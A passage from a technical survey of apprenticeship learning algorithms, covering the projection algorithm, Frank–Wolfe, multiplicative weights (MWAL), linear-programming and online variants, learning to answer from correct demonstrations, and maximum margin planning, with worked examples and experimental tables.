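The proof assumes the expert's policy is among the planner's candidates. An estimate from a few demonstrations can violate this assumption, because it may be a point that no policy reaches. Suppose an expert who takes route C has slightly lucky trips, so the learner's estimate is (0.62, 0.62). Route C is 0.028 away from this estimate, and no mixture of the three routes is closer. With ε = 0.01, the loop would never meet its stopping test. The short version of Abbeel and Ng's proof omits this case, but the longer version proves convergence to a small ball around the estimate.

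Gupta's solver for distances between convex hulls uses a stopping rule that would also work here. If w is the unit vector from μ̄ towards the estimate and μ_new is the planner's output, then no policy can be closer to the estimate than w·(μ̂_E − μ_new). In the example, once the learner has reached route C, this lower bound equals the current distance of 0.028, so the learner can stop because no policy does better.

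An imperfect planner also limits how close the learner can get. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* proves a version of the one-step inequality for a planner whose policies are within some error of optimal. This version guarantees progress only while the square of the distance t is more than 1.5 times the planner's error. With an error of 0.0001, progress is guaranteed until the distance falls to about 0.012. Halving that distance requires reducing the error to a quarter.

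The consequences are worse when the expert has an ability that the learner lacks. Christiano's example is a video game in which the human sometimes collects a star, which the agent cannot learn to do. The classifier learns that whoever collects a star is human, and an agent trained to get stars may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score.

In a milder version, suppose the features are the score and the stars collected. The human achieves (0.8, 1), and the agent can reach (0.8, 0) by ignoring stars or (0, 0.5) by chasing them. The mixture closest to the human chases stars 56% of the time and achieves about (0.35, 0.28). Its distance from the human is 0.85, compared with 1 for ignoring stars. If only the score counts, the agent gets less than half the score it could have had.

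The trade is defensible for a learner that does not know the reward, because the reward might depend on stars. Christiano's remedy requires the human to inspect the classifier, see that it depends on stars, and demonstrate again without collecting any. He thinks the human could plausibly read a linear classifier's rule directly from its coefficients. He expects the problem to be much harder in general, for example if the human and the AI take different kinds of paths through the game and the human cannot easily follow one of the AI's.

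### The Frank–Wolfe interpretation

Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2020) show in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* that the projection algorithm is an instance of the method Frank and Wolfe published in 1956 for minimizing a convex function over a convex set. At each step, the method replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point of the set that minimizes this approximation, and moves part of the way there.

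In apprenticeship learning, Frank–Wolfe minimizes h(x) = ½‖x − μ_E‖² over the polytope of all achievable feature expectations. The gradient at μ̄ is μ̄ − μ_E, so minimizing the linear approximation over the polytope means maximizing (μ_E − μ̄)·μ(π) over policies, which is the planning problem in the projection algorithm. The formula for λ gives the best step size. Zahavy and colleagues remark that the name "projection algorithm" is somewhat ironic, because the advantage of Frank–Wolfe is that it never has to project onto the polytope. Projecting onto it directly would require the feature expectations of every deterministic policy.

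The geometric form of the method was also known before 2004. *Spherical Triangle Algorithm* (2018) credits Gärtner and Jaggi with observing that Gilbert's 1966 algorithm for computing the distance between convex hulls coincides with Frank–Wolfe.

Standard results for Frank–Wolfe bound h by a constant times D²/n after n steps, so the algorithm needs to solve O(k/((1−γ)²ε²)) planning problems, without the logarithmic factor in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The distance then shrinks as 1/√n, and for some sets it is that slow, according to *Convex separation from convex optimization for large-scale problems* (2016). In that paper's example of a rectangle, Gilbert's algorithm converges at a rate of 1/n, but storing just two earlier points lets it finish in a fixed number of steps. The max-margin algorithm also keeps earlier points, since it recomputes the best mixture of all the policies found so far.

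If the expert's point is in the interior of the polytope, as it is for the expert who mixes the three routes, Frank–Wolfe converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by a constant factor at each step. But an expert who is optimal for some non-trivial reward is on the boundary, where the linear rate no longer applies.

Zahavy and colleagues restore exponential convergence by adding "away steps", which lower the probability of an earlier policy that now holds the mixture back. The error then satisfies h ≤ h₁·exp(−ρn), where h₁ is the initial error and ρ = (1−γ)²C²/(8k). The facial distance C is the smallest distance between a face of the polytope and the hull of the corners outside that face.

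This makes the number of planning problems grow with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², but the constant can be very small. In the three-route problem, the distance from C to the line between A and B is 0.141, so the normalized ρ is 0.00125. With that value, this bound allows about 3,700 steps to cut the distance tenfold. The D²/ε² bound guarantees the same cut within about 390 steps, and the projection algorithm finished after two planning problems. In this example the linear rate gives the better guarantee only at much smaller tolerances. A large MDP has many more corners, and some of them may be very close together.

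Zahavy and colleagues ran small experiments in a 5×5 gridworld and a three-lane driving simulator. Averaged over ten runs, the version with away steps clearly outperformed the plain projection algorithm. Its advantage grew when they used more computation for planning and estimating feature expectations, which brought the experiments closer to the theorem's assumptions.

### Choosing a policy from the output

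When the loop stops, the learner has a list of policies. The stopping test guarantees that, for every reward in the class, at least one policy on the list does as well as the expert up to ε, but which one depends on the reward. Abbeel and Ng offer two ways to get a single policy from the list.

The first option is to compute the mixture closest to μ_E, which takes one more quadratic program. The guarantee covers this mixed policy, and nobody has to inspect it, but it may behave strangely. If the three-route learner stops after two routes because ε is 0.15, its mixture takes the fast, crowded route on half its trips and the slow, empty one on the rest. An expert who values both features equally earns 0.6, and the learner earns 0.5.

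To avoid following one policy for the whole trip, a learner can convert the mixture into a single stochastic policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to how often the mixture takes that action there. Policies that visit a state more often therefore have more influence on the action chosen in it. This weighting is why the conversion preserves the feature expectations, while redrawing a policy with fixed probabilities at every step does not.

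The second way is to let a person examine the policies and pick one. Whatever the reward, the best policy on the list does at least as well as the mixture, because the mixture's return is an average of its members' returns, but the person has to recognize it. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point in the convex hull of a set in k dimensions is a mixture of at most k+1 of the set's points, so the person never needs to examine more than k+1 policies, or 16 in the driving problem, however many the loop produced.

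In general, the learner cannot skip this stage and simply use the planner's policy for the last w. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study problems in which the goal is a convex function of how often a policy visits each state and action, a class that includes apprenticeship learning. They prove that for some of these problems, no fixed reward has optimal policies that are exactly the policies that solve the problem. Every reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but reaching the goal may require a random one. For example, the expert at (0.58, 0.57) is inside the triangle formed by the three routes, but every non-zero reward is maximized at a corner or along an edge.

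### The gridworld experiments

The gridworld has 128×128 cells, divided into 64 regions of 16×16 cells. The agent tries to move in one of the four compass directions, but with a 30% chance it moves at random instead. Each region has a reward of zero with probability 0.9 and a random positive weight otherwise, so typically about six regions have rewards. Abbeel and Ng rescaled the weights to sum to 1 and discarded instances with fewer than two rewarded regions. The expert follows the optimal policy.

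In the first experiment the learner knew μ_E exactly. Across 40 runs the two algorithms converged at similar speeds, and the projection version did slightly better. Either version can be ahead at a given step, even though the max-margin version finds the best mixture of its policies, because after the first few rounds the two plan with different rewards and collect different policies.

The second experiment varied the number of demonstrations and compared apprenticeship learning with three simpler methods. The first copies the expert's action in states that appear in the demonstrations and acts at random elsewhere. The other two learn one rule per region, either choosing each action as often as the expert did there or always choosing the expert's most common action. With little data, the regional rules beat the copying method because they apply the demonstrated behavior to the rest of the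 region. But they never reach the expert's performance, since a good policy needs different actions in different parts of a region. Apprenticeship learning avoids this limitation because it uses the regions only to describe the reward, and the planner can still choose a different action in every cell.

In this experiment, the reward is linear in the features, the expert is optimal and the planner is exact, so the results show how quickly the method works when its assumptions hold.

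### Five driving styles

In the driving simulator the learner's car travels at a fixed 25 m/s, faster than all the other cars, and can steer into one of three lanes or off the road on either side. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

- Nice: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle lane, the middle to the left, and any lane to driving off the road.
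- Nasty: hit as many cars as possible.
- Right lane nice: drive in the right lane, but leave the road to avoid cars there.
- Right lane nasty: drive off the road on the right, but return to hit cars in the right lane.
- Middle lane: stay in the middle lane and crash into any car in it.

For each style, the table lists the demonstrator's percentage of time first and the learned driver's second. Neither spent more than 0.04% of the time off the road on the left.

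| Style | Colliding | Left lane | Middle lane | Right lane | Off road, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0 / 0.01 | 13.3 / 9.0 | 20.3 / 22.9 | 59.8 / 60.4 | 6.6 / 7.6 |
| Nasty | 11.7 / 13.3 | 6.3 / 10.5 | 46.7 / 32.0 | 47.0 / 57.6 | 0 / 0 |
| Right lane nice | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 70.6 / 74.5 | 29.1 / 25.5 |
| Right lane nasty | 6.0 / 5.7 | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0 | 29.1 / 26.7 | 70.6 / 73.3 |
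| Middle lane | 6.0 / 5.4 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

The learned drivers are easy to recognize. The nasty one even collides more than its demonstrator, which counts as an improvement if hitting cars is the goal. (The demonstrator's lane percentages in the two right-lane styles are exact mirror images, an odd coincidence for two drives by hand, even though the styles are opposites by design.)

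Abbeel and Ng also list the weights behind each learned driver and find that they generally make intuitive sense. The nice driver's reward penalizes collisions and favors the right lane, and the nasty driver's reward gives collisions a large positive weight. But the nice driver's weights for the left and middle lanes are almost identical, at 0.0077 and 0.0078, although the demonstrator preferred the middle lane to the left. The middle-lane driver's reward gives collisions a small positive weight, although the demonstrator was supposed to ignore the other cars. Each learned driver is optimal for its listed weights, up to the planner's approximations, because the planner produced it from them, but the demonstrator may have had different weights.

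Each style had only one demonstration, so the targets are uncertain. The nice demonstrator's 13% in the left lane may reflect a habit or the traffic during those two minutes. *Bootstrapping Apprenticeship Learning* (2010) finds that the quality of learned policies is "highly sensitive" to errors in estimating the expert's feature counts when the demonstrations cover only a small part of a large state space. Matching the percentages more closely might therefore not have produced a better driver. *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation* (Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues, 2008) used a few demonstrations to infer the trade-offs between costs for a robotic car in a parking lot.

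The driving experiment does not test the performance guarantee because there is no true reward with which to measure the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's. Abbeel and Ng also ran the algorithm for 30 iterations and selected one policy by inspection, instead of using the mixture that the guarantee covers.

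## The zero-sum game version and doing better than the expert

Feature matching keeps the learner close even to a bad expert because it guards against implausible reward functions, such as one that favors hitting cars. Syed and Schapire exclude such functions and ask by how much the learner can outperform the expert under every remaining one.

### The game

The zero-sum game version allows only weight vectors whose entries are non-negative and sum to 1. The designer therefore has to define each feature so that a higher value is never worse, for example "not touching another car" instead of "touching another car". Feature values may range from −1 to 1.

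The learner picks a mixed policy ψ. An adversary then picks an allowed weight vector w, and the learner receives w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E), its lead over the expert under the reward w·φ. The adversary wants this lead to be as small as possible, so one player's gain is the other's loss and the game is zero-sum. The largest lead the learner can guarantee is the value of the game,

v* = max_ψ min_w w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E).

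A weighted average of the learner's leads over the expert on the separate features is never smaller than the smallest lead. The adversary can therefore play optimally by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner compares worst with the expert, and v* is the largest lead the learner can have on every feature at once.

Suppose the expert in the three-route problem takes routes A and B equally often, which gives feature expectations of (0.5, 0.5). A learner that matches them earns 0.5 under every allowed reward, as the expert does. The game's solution is route C, which has feature expectations of (0.6, 0.6). It is better than the expert by 0.1 on both features, and therefore by 0.1 under every allowed reward. No mixture of the routes exceeds 0.6 on both features, so v* = 0.1.

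The value is never negative. This would be obvious if the learner could simply play the expert's policy, but Syed and Schapire give it only mixtures of deterministic policies, and the expert may act at random. They use von Neumann's minimax theorem, by which the order of play makes no difference in a zero-sum game whose players may randomize:

max_ψ min_w w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E) = min_w max_ψ w·(μ(ψ) − μ_E).

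On the right-hand side, the adversary chooses a reward first, and the learner then plans for it. For any fixed reward, some deterministic policy is optimal and so at least as good as the expert. The learner's lead over the expert is therefore at least zero whatever reward the adversary chooses, so v* ≥ 0.

The right-hand side also shows when the learner can expect to gain. For a fixed w, the most the learner can gain over the expert is the expert's regret under w. So v* is the smallest regret the expert could have under any allowed reward, and the learner is guaranteed to beat the expert only if no allowed reward makes the expert optimal. The expert who alternates between A and B is never optimal, because route C is worth 0.6 whatever the weights. If the expert always takes C, v* is zero because C would be optimal at w₁ = 0.5, even if the true w₁ is 0.7 and C is a mistake.

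### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Written as a table, the game has one row per feature and one column per deterministic policy, far too many columns to list. Syed and Schapire therefore adapt a method that Freund and Schapire had developed for very large games. Their algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), uses the same two operations as the projection algorithm, planning for a given reward and computing a policy's feature expectations:

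1. Give each of the k features a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum to get w, and find an optimal policy for the reward w·φ.
3. Compute the policy's feature expectations μ and turn its lead on each feature into a score between 0 and 1, gᵢ = ((1−γ)(μᵢ − μ̂_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4.
4. Multiply the weight of feature i by β raised to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for T rounds, then return the mixed policy that draws each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

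Since β is less than 1, a feature loses more weight the further ahead the learner is on it. The next reward then puts more emphasis on the features where the learner is behind.

Suppose an expert uses route A on 80% of trips and route B on 20%, with feature expectations (0.8, 0.2). With equal weights the planner chooses C, which is 0.2 behind the expert on speed and 0.4 ahead on clearance from pedestrians. The weight on speed rises until it passes 0.6 and A becomes the best route. Route A is 0.2 ahead of the expert on speed and 0.2 behind on clearance, so the weight on speed falls again. After that, the weight stays close to 0.6, and the planner chooses A in about three rounds out of five. The table shows the mixture the algorithm returns for different numbers of rounds.

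| Rounds | Share of A | Share of C | Lead on speed | Lead on clearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 45% | 55% | −0.020 | 0.130 |
| 1,000 | 56% | 44% | 0.022 | 0.067 |
| 10,000 | 59% | 41% | 0.034 | 0.048 |
| Solution of the game | 60% | 40% | 0.040 | 0.040 |

The early rounds, in which the planner chose only C, remain in the mixture and slow its convergence. With ten times as many rounds, the shortfall from v* = 0.04 shrinks by a factor of about three, consistent with the theoretical 1/√T rate.

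The guarantee follows from two facts. In every round the planner finds the best policy for the current weights, so its lead under those weights is at least v*, by the right-hand side of the minimax equation. And the multiplicative update ensures that the adversary does nearly as well, on average, as if it had put all its weight from the start on the feature that turned out worst for the learner. On that worst feature, the mixture's lead is therefore at least v* minus a small error, and on the other features it is at least as large. With probability at least 1−δ, given enough demonstrations,

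V(ψ) ≥ V(π_E) + v* − ε.

The tolerance ε also accounts for errors in the planner, errors in the computed feature expectations, and features that do not quite express the true reward. Unlike the bound for matching, this bound does not limit how high the learner's return can be.

The number of rounds for MWAL grows as log k/((1−γ)²ε²), while the bound for the projection algorithm grows in proportion to k or slightly faster. Syed and Schapire call the savings tremendous when there are many features, but there are none when there are few. For 15 features and a normalized tolerance of 0.05, the constants in their theorem give about 44,000 rounds, while the sharper D²/ε² bound for the projection algorithm gives 24,000 if half the tolerance goes to sampling error. For the 64 features of the gridworld, the bounds are 67,000 rounds for MWAL and 102,000 for the projection algorithm, and MWAL's advantage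 keeps growing as features are added.

### What knowing the signs is worth

The possible gain over the expert comes from knowing which features are good. Syed and Schapire show this by removing that knowledge. They add the negation of every feature, and also a feature that is always zero, so that the weights on the real features can add up to less than 1. The enlarged reward class contains every reward in the original linear class.

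If the learner beats the expert on a feature, it again falls short under the opposite reward, so v* = 0 and the learner's best strategy is again to match the expert. Route C now does 0.1 worse than the expert who alternates between A and B if the adversary picks the negation of speed. The extra features add little computation, because doubling k adds only a constant to log k.

Syed and Schapire recommend including both versions of a feature only when its sign is uncertain. One such pair brings v* down to zero, but the learner may still be able to improve on other features. Suppose the designer is sure that speed is good but unsure about clearance, and the expert is again at (0.5, 0.5). The learner must then keep clearance at 0.5, but it can raise speed from 0.5 to 0.67 by taking route C on five trips in six and route A on the sixth. This mixture and a plain copy of the expert both have a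 worst-case lead of zero, so the game's objective does not favor the faster one. The driving experiments contain similar ties.

### A fast expert, a bad expert and no expert

Syed and Schapire's driving simulator has three features. The collision feature is 0 while the car touches another car and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three possible speeds. Besides the bad expert, they used a fast expert, who drives at top speed and is indifferent to collisions. The projection algorithm also reproduced the fast expert's figures exactly.

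| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, watching the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, watching the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bound does not explain why MWAL halved the fast expert's collisions. That expert already drives at top speed and never leaves the road, so no policy can beat it on either of those features, and v* = 0. An exact copy of the expert would also have satisfied the guarantee. The improvement comes from which of the tied solutions MWAL happens to return.

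The last row uses a version of the algorithm that needs no demonstrations. It sets μ_E to zero, so the learner maximizes its return under the worst allowed reward instead of its lead over the expert. In the three-route problem this gives route C, with a guaranteed value of 0.6. In the simulator it gives a driver who goes as fast as possible without risking a collision or leaving the road. Syed and Schapire call this the best policy for the worst-case reward, but a slow driver who avoided cars and grass would do equally well by this criterion. The speed feature never falls below 1/2 and the other two never rise above it, so the worst reward never needs to involve speed.

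In the table, MWAL's driver has the same figures with the bad expert's demonstrations as with no demonstrations. Its improvement on the bad expert therefore seems to come mostly from the features and little from the demonstrations. It is an improvement only if the signs of the features are right. If the goal were actually to hit other cars, the projection algorithm's copy of the expert would be the better driver.

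### One linear program instead of many rounds

When the learner has an explicit description of the environment, it can solve the whole game at once, as Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed. Their variables x(s,a) are the expected discounted number of times the learner takes action a in state s. Writing α(s) for the probability of starting in s, the program is:

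maximize B, subject to

- B ≤ Σ φᵢ(s)·x(s,a) − μ̂_E,ᵢ for every feature i, summing over all states and actions;
- Σₐ x(s,a) = α(s) + γ Σ x(s′,a)·P(s | s′,a) for every state s, where the second sum runs over all states s′ and actions a;
- x(s,a) ≥ 0.

The first constraint makes B a lower bound on the learner's lead over the expert on every feature. The second balances flow by requiring visits to each state s to equal starts in s plus discounted arrivals. Syed and colleagues prove that every solution of these flow constraints corresponds to a policy that chooses action a in state s with probability x(s,a)/Σₐ x(s,a). The program therefore returns one ordinary policy, with no random draw among policies at the start. If the estimates of the expert's feature expectations are within ε of the truth, the policy's lead over the expert is at least v* − 2ε under every allowed reward.

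In gridworlds like Abbeel and Ng's, the linear program took 80 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's value on a 128×128 grid with 64 regions, while the fastest variant of MWAL took 308 seconds. On a 48×48 grid where each cell was its own region, giving 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds and the fastest variant of MWAL took 1,128.

The experts in those gridworlds were optimal. In a driving simulator, Syed and colleagues then used three experts who each did as well as possible on one feature and were mediocre on the other two. When the true reward was the one the expert was optimizing, both algorithms equaled the expert. The table gives the average values over 10,000 randomly drawn rewards. (They are too high for weights that sum to 1, so only comparisons within a row mean anything.)

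| Expert | Expert's value | Linear program | MWAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives fast | 8.25 | 8.84 | 9.83 |
| Avoids cars | 6.32 | 7.26 | 8.76 |
| Stays on the road | 7.49 | 8.12 | 9.74 |

Each of these experts is optimal for some allowed reward, so v* = 0 and neither algorithm is guaranteed to improve on the expert. Syed and colleagues describe the linear program's weaker results as poor tie-breaking among policies that are better than the expert. A solver may stop at any solution with the largest B. MWAL's weights never reach zero, so every policy it collects is optimal for a reward that counts all the features.

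They suspected that the theory understated what MWAL can do. Syed later gave an explanation in his doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards* (2010). He shows that, under certain technical assumptions about the game, the multiplicative-weights method finds a lexicographically optimal strategy, which also takes advantage of an adversary who plays badly. In apprenticeship learning, the adversary plays badly whenever the true reward is not the worst one for the learner, which is usually the case. A designer who suspects that the expert is poor therefore has reason to prefer MWAL, the slower algorithm, although both algorithms have the same worst-case guarantee.

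### Learning while acting

MWAL solves a planning problem in every round and counts only the quality of the final policy. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021), in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, consider a learner that acts in the real environment from the start, without knowing the transition probabilities, and pays for its poor performance along the way. They measure the total shortfall over K episodes,

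max_c Σₖ [V_c(πₖ) − V_c(π_E)],

where c is a cost function, V_c is the expected total cost of an episode, and πₖ is the policy in episode k. Shani and colleagues call this total regret, but in the terms used here it is an accumulated gap to the expert, taken under whichever cost makes it largest. Their theorem lets the cost of each action in each state, at each step, be any number between 0 and 1.

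In their algorithm, the learner and the adversary both take small steps instead of solving their problems completely. After each episode, the learner estimates Q(s,a), the expected remaining cost of taking action a in state s. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(−ηQ(s,a)), where η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The adversary raises the cost of whatever the learner does more often than the expert and lowers the cost of whatever it does less often. To encourage exploration, the learner also subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried.

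With H steps per episode, S states, A actions and N expert trajectories, the accumulated gap is, up to logarithmic factors, at most of order

√(H⁴S²A·K) + √(H³SA/N)·K.

The first term, once divided by K, shrinks as the learner gains experience. The second term comes from the error in estimating the expert's behavior, so only more demonstrations reduce it. This bound again depends on the number of states because the cost class is no longer defined by a few features.

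This learner has no guarantee of beating the expert. If the class of costs contains c, it also contains 1 − c, and since all episodes are equally long, a policy that does better than the expert under c does worse by the same amount under 1 − c. Shani and colleagues prove that measuring the learner against the expert is the same as measuring it against the best solution of the game, so the value of their game is zero, as it is in MWAL when the features include the negation of each feature.

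Shani and colleagues also tested whether a learner that only has to imitate an expert needs to explore at all. In a small environment, averaged over 400 runs for each number of demonstrations, the accumulated gap was consistently lower with the exploration bonus. A version with neural-network policies learned to control simulated robots from ten demonstrations and did better than generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a popular method that trains a network to tell the learner's behavior from the expert's. They were surprised that costs linear in the features did almost as well as costs computed by a neural network.

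### Answering from correct demonstrations

Because MWAL's bounds depend on k only through its logarithm, a learner can use one feature for every candidate reward. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, by Joshi, Li and colleagues, presents a very similar method. The paper was posted in October 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. It studies supervised fine-tuning, the stage at which developers train a language model on questions paired with good answers.

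They model it as a contextual bandit, a decision problem that ends after one action. The learner sees a question x, gives an answer y, and earns a reward r(x,y) that it never observes. In the simplest case, r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A question may have millions of correct answers, but a demonstration shows only one. The learner knows a finite class R of rewards that contains the true one, and it has to answer new questions nearly as well as the demonstrator.

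Fine-tuning normally maximizes likelihood, choosing the policy that gives the demonstrated answers the highest probability. Joshi and colleagues show that this can fail even with two possible answers, 0 and 1, and two possible rewards. Under the reward r₀, only 0 is correct on every question, while under r₀₁ both answers are correct. If r₀ is the true reward, every demonstration is 0, and no number of demonstrations rules out r₀₁. A policy that maximizes likelihood among all policies that give only correct answers under one of the two rewards will reproduce 0 on the questions in the training data, but it may answer 1 on any other question. If the training data cover only a tiny share of the questions, its accuracy can be arbitrarily close to zero.

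The theorem says that some likelihood-maximizing policy fails in this way. Another answers 0 everywhere and is always right, but both have the same likelihood. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can also fail when the policies are restricted to one per reward, each choosing uniformly among the answers its reward accepts, and here the maximizer is unique. Suppose there is one question, the true reward accepts 101 answers, a false reward accepts 100, and the only answer they share is the one the demonstrator always gives. The policy for the false reward gives that answer with probability 1/100, compared with 1/101 for the true reward's policy, so maximum likelihood selects the false reward's policy, which is correct 1% of the time.

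Their own learner keeps a weight for every reward in R, starting at 1. For each question it gives the answer with the largest total weight of rewards accepting it. It then sees the demonstration and updates the weights:

- A reward that rejects the demonstrated answer drops to zero.
- A reward that accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the learner's own answer doubles.
- The other weights stay the same.

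In both counterexamples this learner is right from the start, because it chooses the answer that both rewards accept. In general, if the demonstrations are always correct, it makes at most log₂|R| mistakes, whatever order the questions come in. Each update doubles the weight of the rewards that accept the demonstrated answer but not the learner's. It also removes at least the weight of the rewards that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstrated one. The weight removed is at least as large as the weight added, because the learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it. The total weight therefore never rises above its initial value |R|. The true reward's weight doubles every time the learner is wrong, so after M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, and 2ᴹ ≤ |R|.

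The doubling is essential because a learner that only discards refuted rewards and follows the majority of the rest can make a number of mistakes proportional to |R|. The learner gets no feedback on which of its answers were wrong, so it has to raise the weight of every reward under which its answer is wrong, whether or not that reward is the true one.

To answer new questions after training, the learner picks a random point in its single pass through the m demonstrations and uses the weights it had there. If the demonstrations are always optimal, then with probability at least 1−δ its value falls short of the best achievable by at most

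(16 log|R| + 12 log(2/δ)) / m.

For a million possible rewards and δ = 0.05, about 5,300 demonstrations reduce the shortfall to 0.05. For a million times as many rewards, about 9,700 are enough. If the demonstrator is imperfect, the shortfall is measured against the demonstrator and shrinks more slowly, as 1/√m in the worst case.

Joshi and colleagues believe that Syed and Schapire's analysis, adapted to this setting, would give the 1/√m rate for any finite class. They themselves contribute the faster rate for optimal demonstrations and an algorithm that goes through the data once. They describe the approach as hedging across rewards and distinguish it from inverse reinforcement learning because the weighted reward is not meant to explain the demonstrator.

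These results do not show that fine-tuning by likelihood fails in practice. Likelihood works well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class, and the dispute is over whether that assumption is more realistic for the demonstrator's style or for what makes an answer correct. The new method is also far from usable for language models. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026), in the conference version of the paper, note that a direct implementation needs time and memory proportional to |R|, which is exponential in the number of parameters. For a reward model with a billion 32-bit parameters, even the logarithm of |R| is about 22 billion, and the bound would require about 7 trillion demonstrations for an error of 0.05. The paper leaves open how to treat continuous reward classes and which class to use in fine-tuning, where the developer starts with a pretrained policy and no reward class.

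## Maximum margin planning: fitting one reward to the demonstrations

The algorithms of Abbeel and Ng and of Syed and Schapire return a policy for the environment in which the expert acted. An outdoor robot also has to plan on maps without expert demonstrations. In *Maximum Margin Planning*, Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) fit a single reward to demonstrations on several maps, so that a planner using this reward produces plans like the expert's. On a new map, the robot computes the reward from the map's features and the learned weights, then uses it to plan.

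A robot's perception system detects slopes, colors and obstacles, and its planner uses a cost for every location. Maximum margin planning (MMP) learns to convert these features into costs, so engineers no longer have to tune the conversion rules by hand.

### The objective

Each training example i consists of a map with its own features, start and goal, together with the expert's plan yᵢ. Write fᵢ(y) for the sum of the features along a plan y, or its expected value if outcomes are random. The plan's score is then w·fᵢ(y). The designer also chooses a loss Lᵢ(y), which is zero for the expert's plan and grows as y departs from it. For paths, a natural choice is the number of states that the planner visits and the expert did not. MMP chooses w to minimize

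(λ/2)‖w‖² + (1/n) Σᵢ [ maxᵧ (w·fᵢ(y) + Lᵢ(y)) − w·fᵢ(yᵢ) ],

where n is the number of examples and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty on large weights.

The expression in square brackets is the structured hinge loss. It is zero if the expert's plan outscores every other plan by at least the other plan's loss, and otherwise it equals the largest shortfall. The required margin is small for a plan that barely differs from the expert's and large for a very different one. *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* (2021) presents this as the generalization of the SVM margin from two labels to any finite set of outputs.

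The zero reward no longer fits the demonstrations perfectly, because with w = 0 the hinge equals the largest possible loss. The penalty on ‖w‖² is needed because multiplying w by a large enough number turns any positive lead into one of the required size.

In the three-route problem, suppose the expert takes route C and the loss is 1 for A or B. The shortest weight vector that satisfies both margins is (5, 5), which gives C a score of 6 and A and B scores of 5. The weights (0.6, 0.4) were consistent with the expert's choice but left A tied with C, so a planner could return A. The hinge is 1 under these weights, and scaling them up does not reduce it because A and C stay tied.

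### Planning with the loss added

The learner can find the maximum over all possible plans in the objective without listing them, because MMP requires the loss to be a sum over the state–action pairs a plan visits. The learner adds each pair's loss to that pair's reward and runs the ordinary planner, a step called loss-augmented planning. On a road network this is a shortest-path problem, and *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes solving it with Dijkstra's algorithm.

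If yᵢ* is the loss-augmented plan for example i, the learner updates the weights by

w ← w − α( λw + (1/n) Σᵢ [fᵢ(yᵢ*) − fᵢ(yᵢ)] ),

where α is the step size. The expression multiplied by α is a subgradient, which replaces the gradient where a convex function has a corner, as the hinge does when two plans tie. The update raises the weights on features that the expert's plans contain more of than the loss-augmented plans, and lowers the others.

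For example, suppose the three-route learner starts at w = 0, with a step size of 1 and a negligible λ. Routes A and B tie in the loss-augmented problem. If the planner picks A, the weights move to (−0.4, 0.6). The planner then picks B, and the weights move to (0.2, 0.2). An ordinary planner would now choose C, but C leads by only 0.04 and the required margin is 1. The updates therefore continue, adding 0.2 to each weight every two steps, and the weights reach (5, 5) after 50 steps.

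The objective is convex, so the subgradient method cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. With a small constant step size it quickly reaches a neighborhood of the minimum, and with steps that shrink as 1/t it reaches the minimum itself, but more slowly. Ratliff and colleagues also write the problem as a single quadratic program, which is at least as hard to solve as the linear program for one MDP. The subgradient method can instead use any fast planner, such as the path-finding algorithm A*.

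### What the hinge bounds

Let ŷ be the plan that the ordinary planner returns for w on map i. Then

Lᵢ(ŷ) ≤ Lᵢ(ŷ) + w·fᵢ(ŷ) − w·fᵢ(yᵢ)
≤ maxᵧ (Lᵢ(y) + w·fᵢ(y)) − w·fᵢ(yᵢ).

The first inequality holds because the planner's plan scores at least as well as the expert's under w. The second holds because ŷ is one of the plans in the maximum. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell explain in *Learning to Search* that the learner minimizes this convex upper bound because the loss of the planner's output is not convex in w.

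The bound limits how far the planner departs from the expert on the training maps. Ratliff and colleagues also consider a learner that faces a sequence of new maps. It plans on each map, then sees the correct plan and updates its weights. If some weight vector w* satisfies every margin on all n maps, the total loss is at most ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per map tends to zero as n grows. This bound does not depend on the number of states. They note that assigning a loss of 1 to every imperfect path would give a much weaker bound that grows with the size of the map.

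None of these bounds guarantees that the learner earns nearly the expert's return under every reward in the linear class. Ratliff and colleagues consider that guarantee to rest on the strong assumptions that the expert acts almost optimally in the MDP and that the learner can nearly match the expert's feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's inequality needs the second assumption but not the first. MMP is designed only to reproduce the expert's behavior and is "agnostic" about whether a true reward exists.

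### When a small loss implies a small gap

A suitable loss makes MMP's bound a performance guarantee as well. Write ρ_E(s,a) and ρ(s,a) for the expected number of times the expert and the learner take action a in state s. If every reward R(s,a) is between −1 and 1, the gap satisfies

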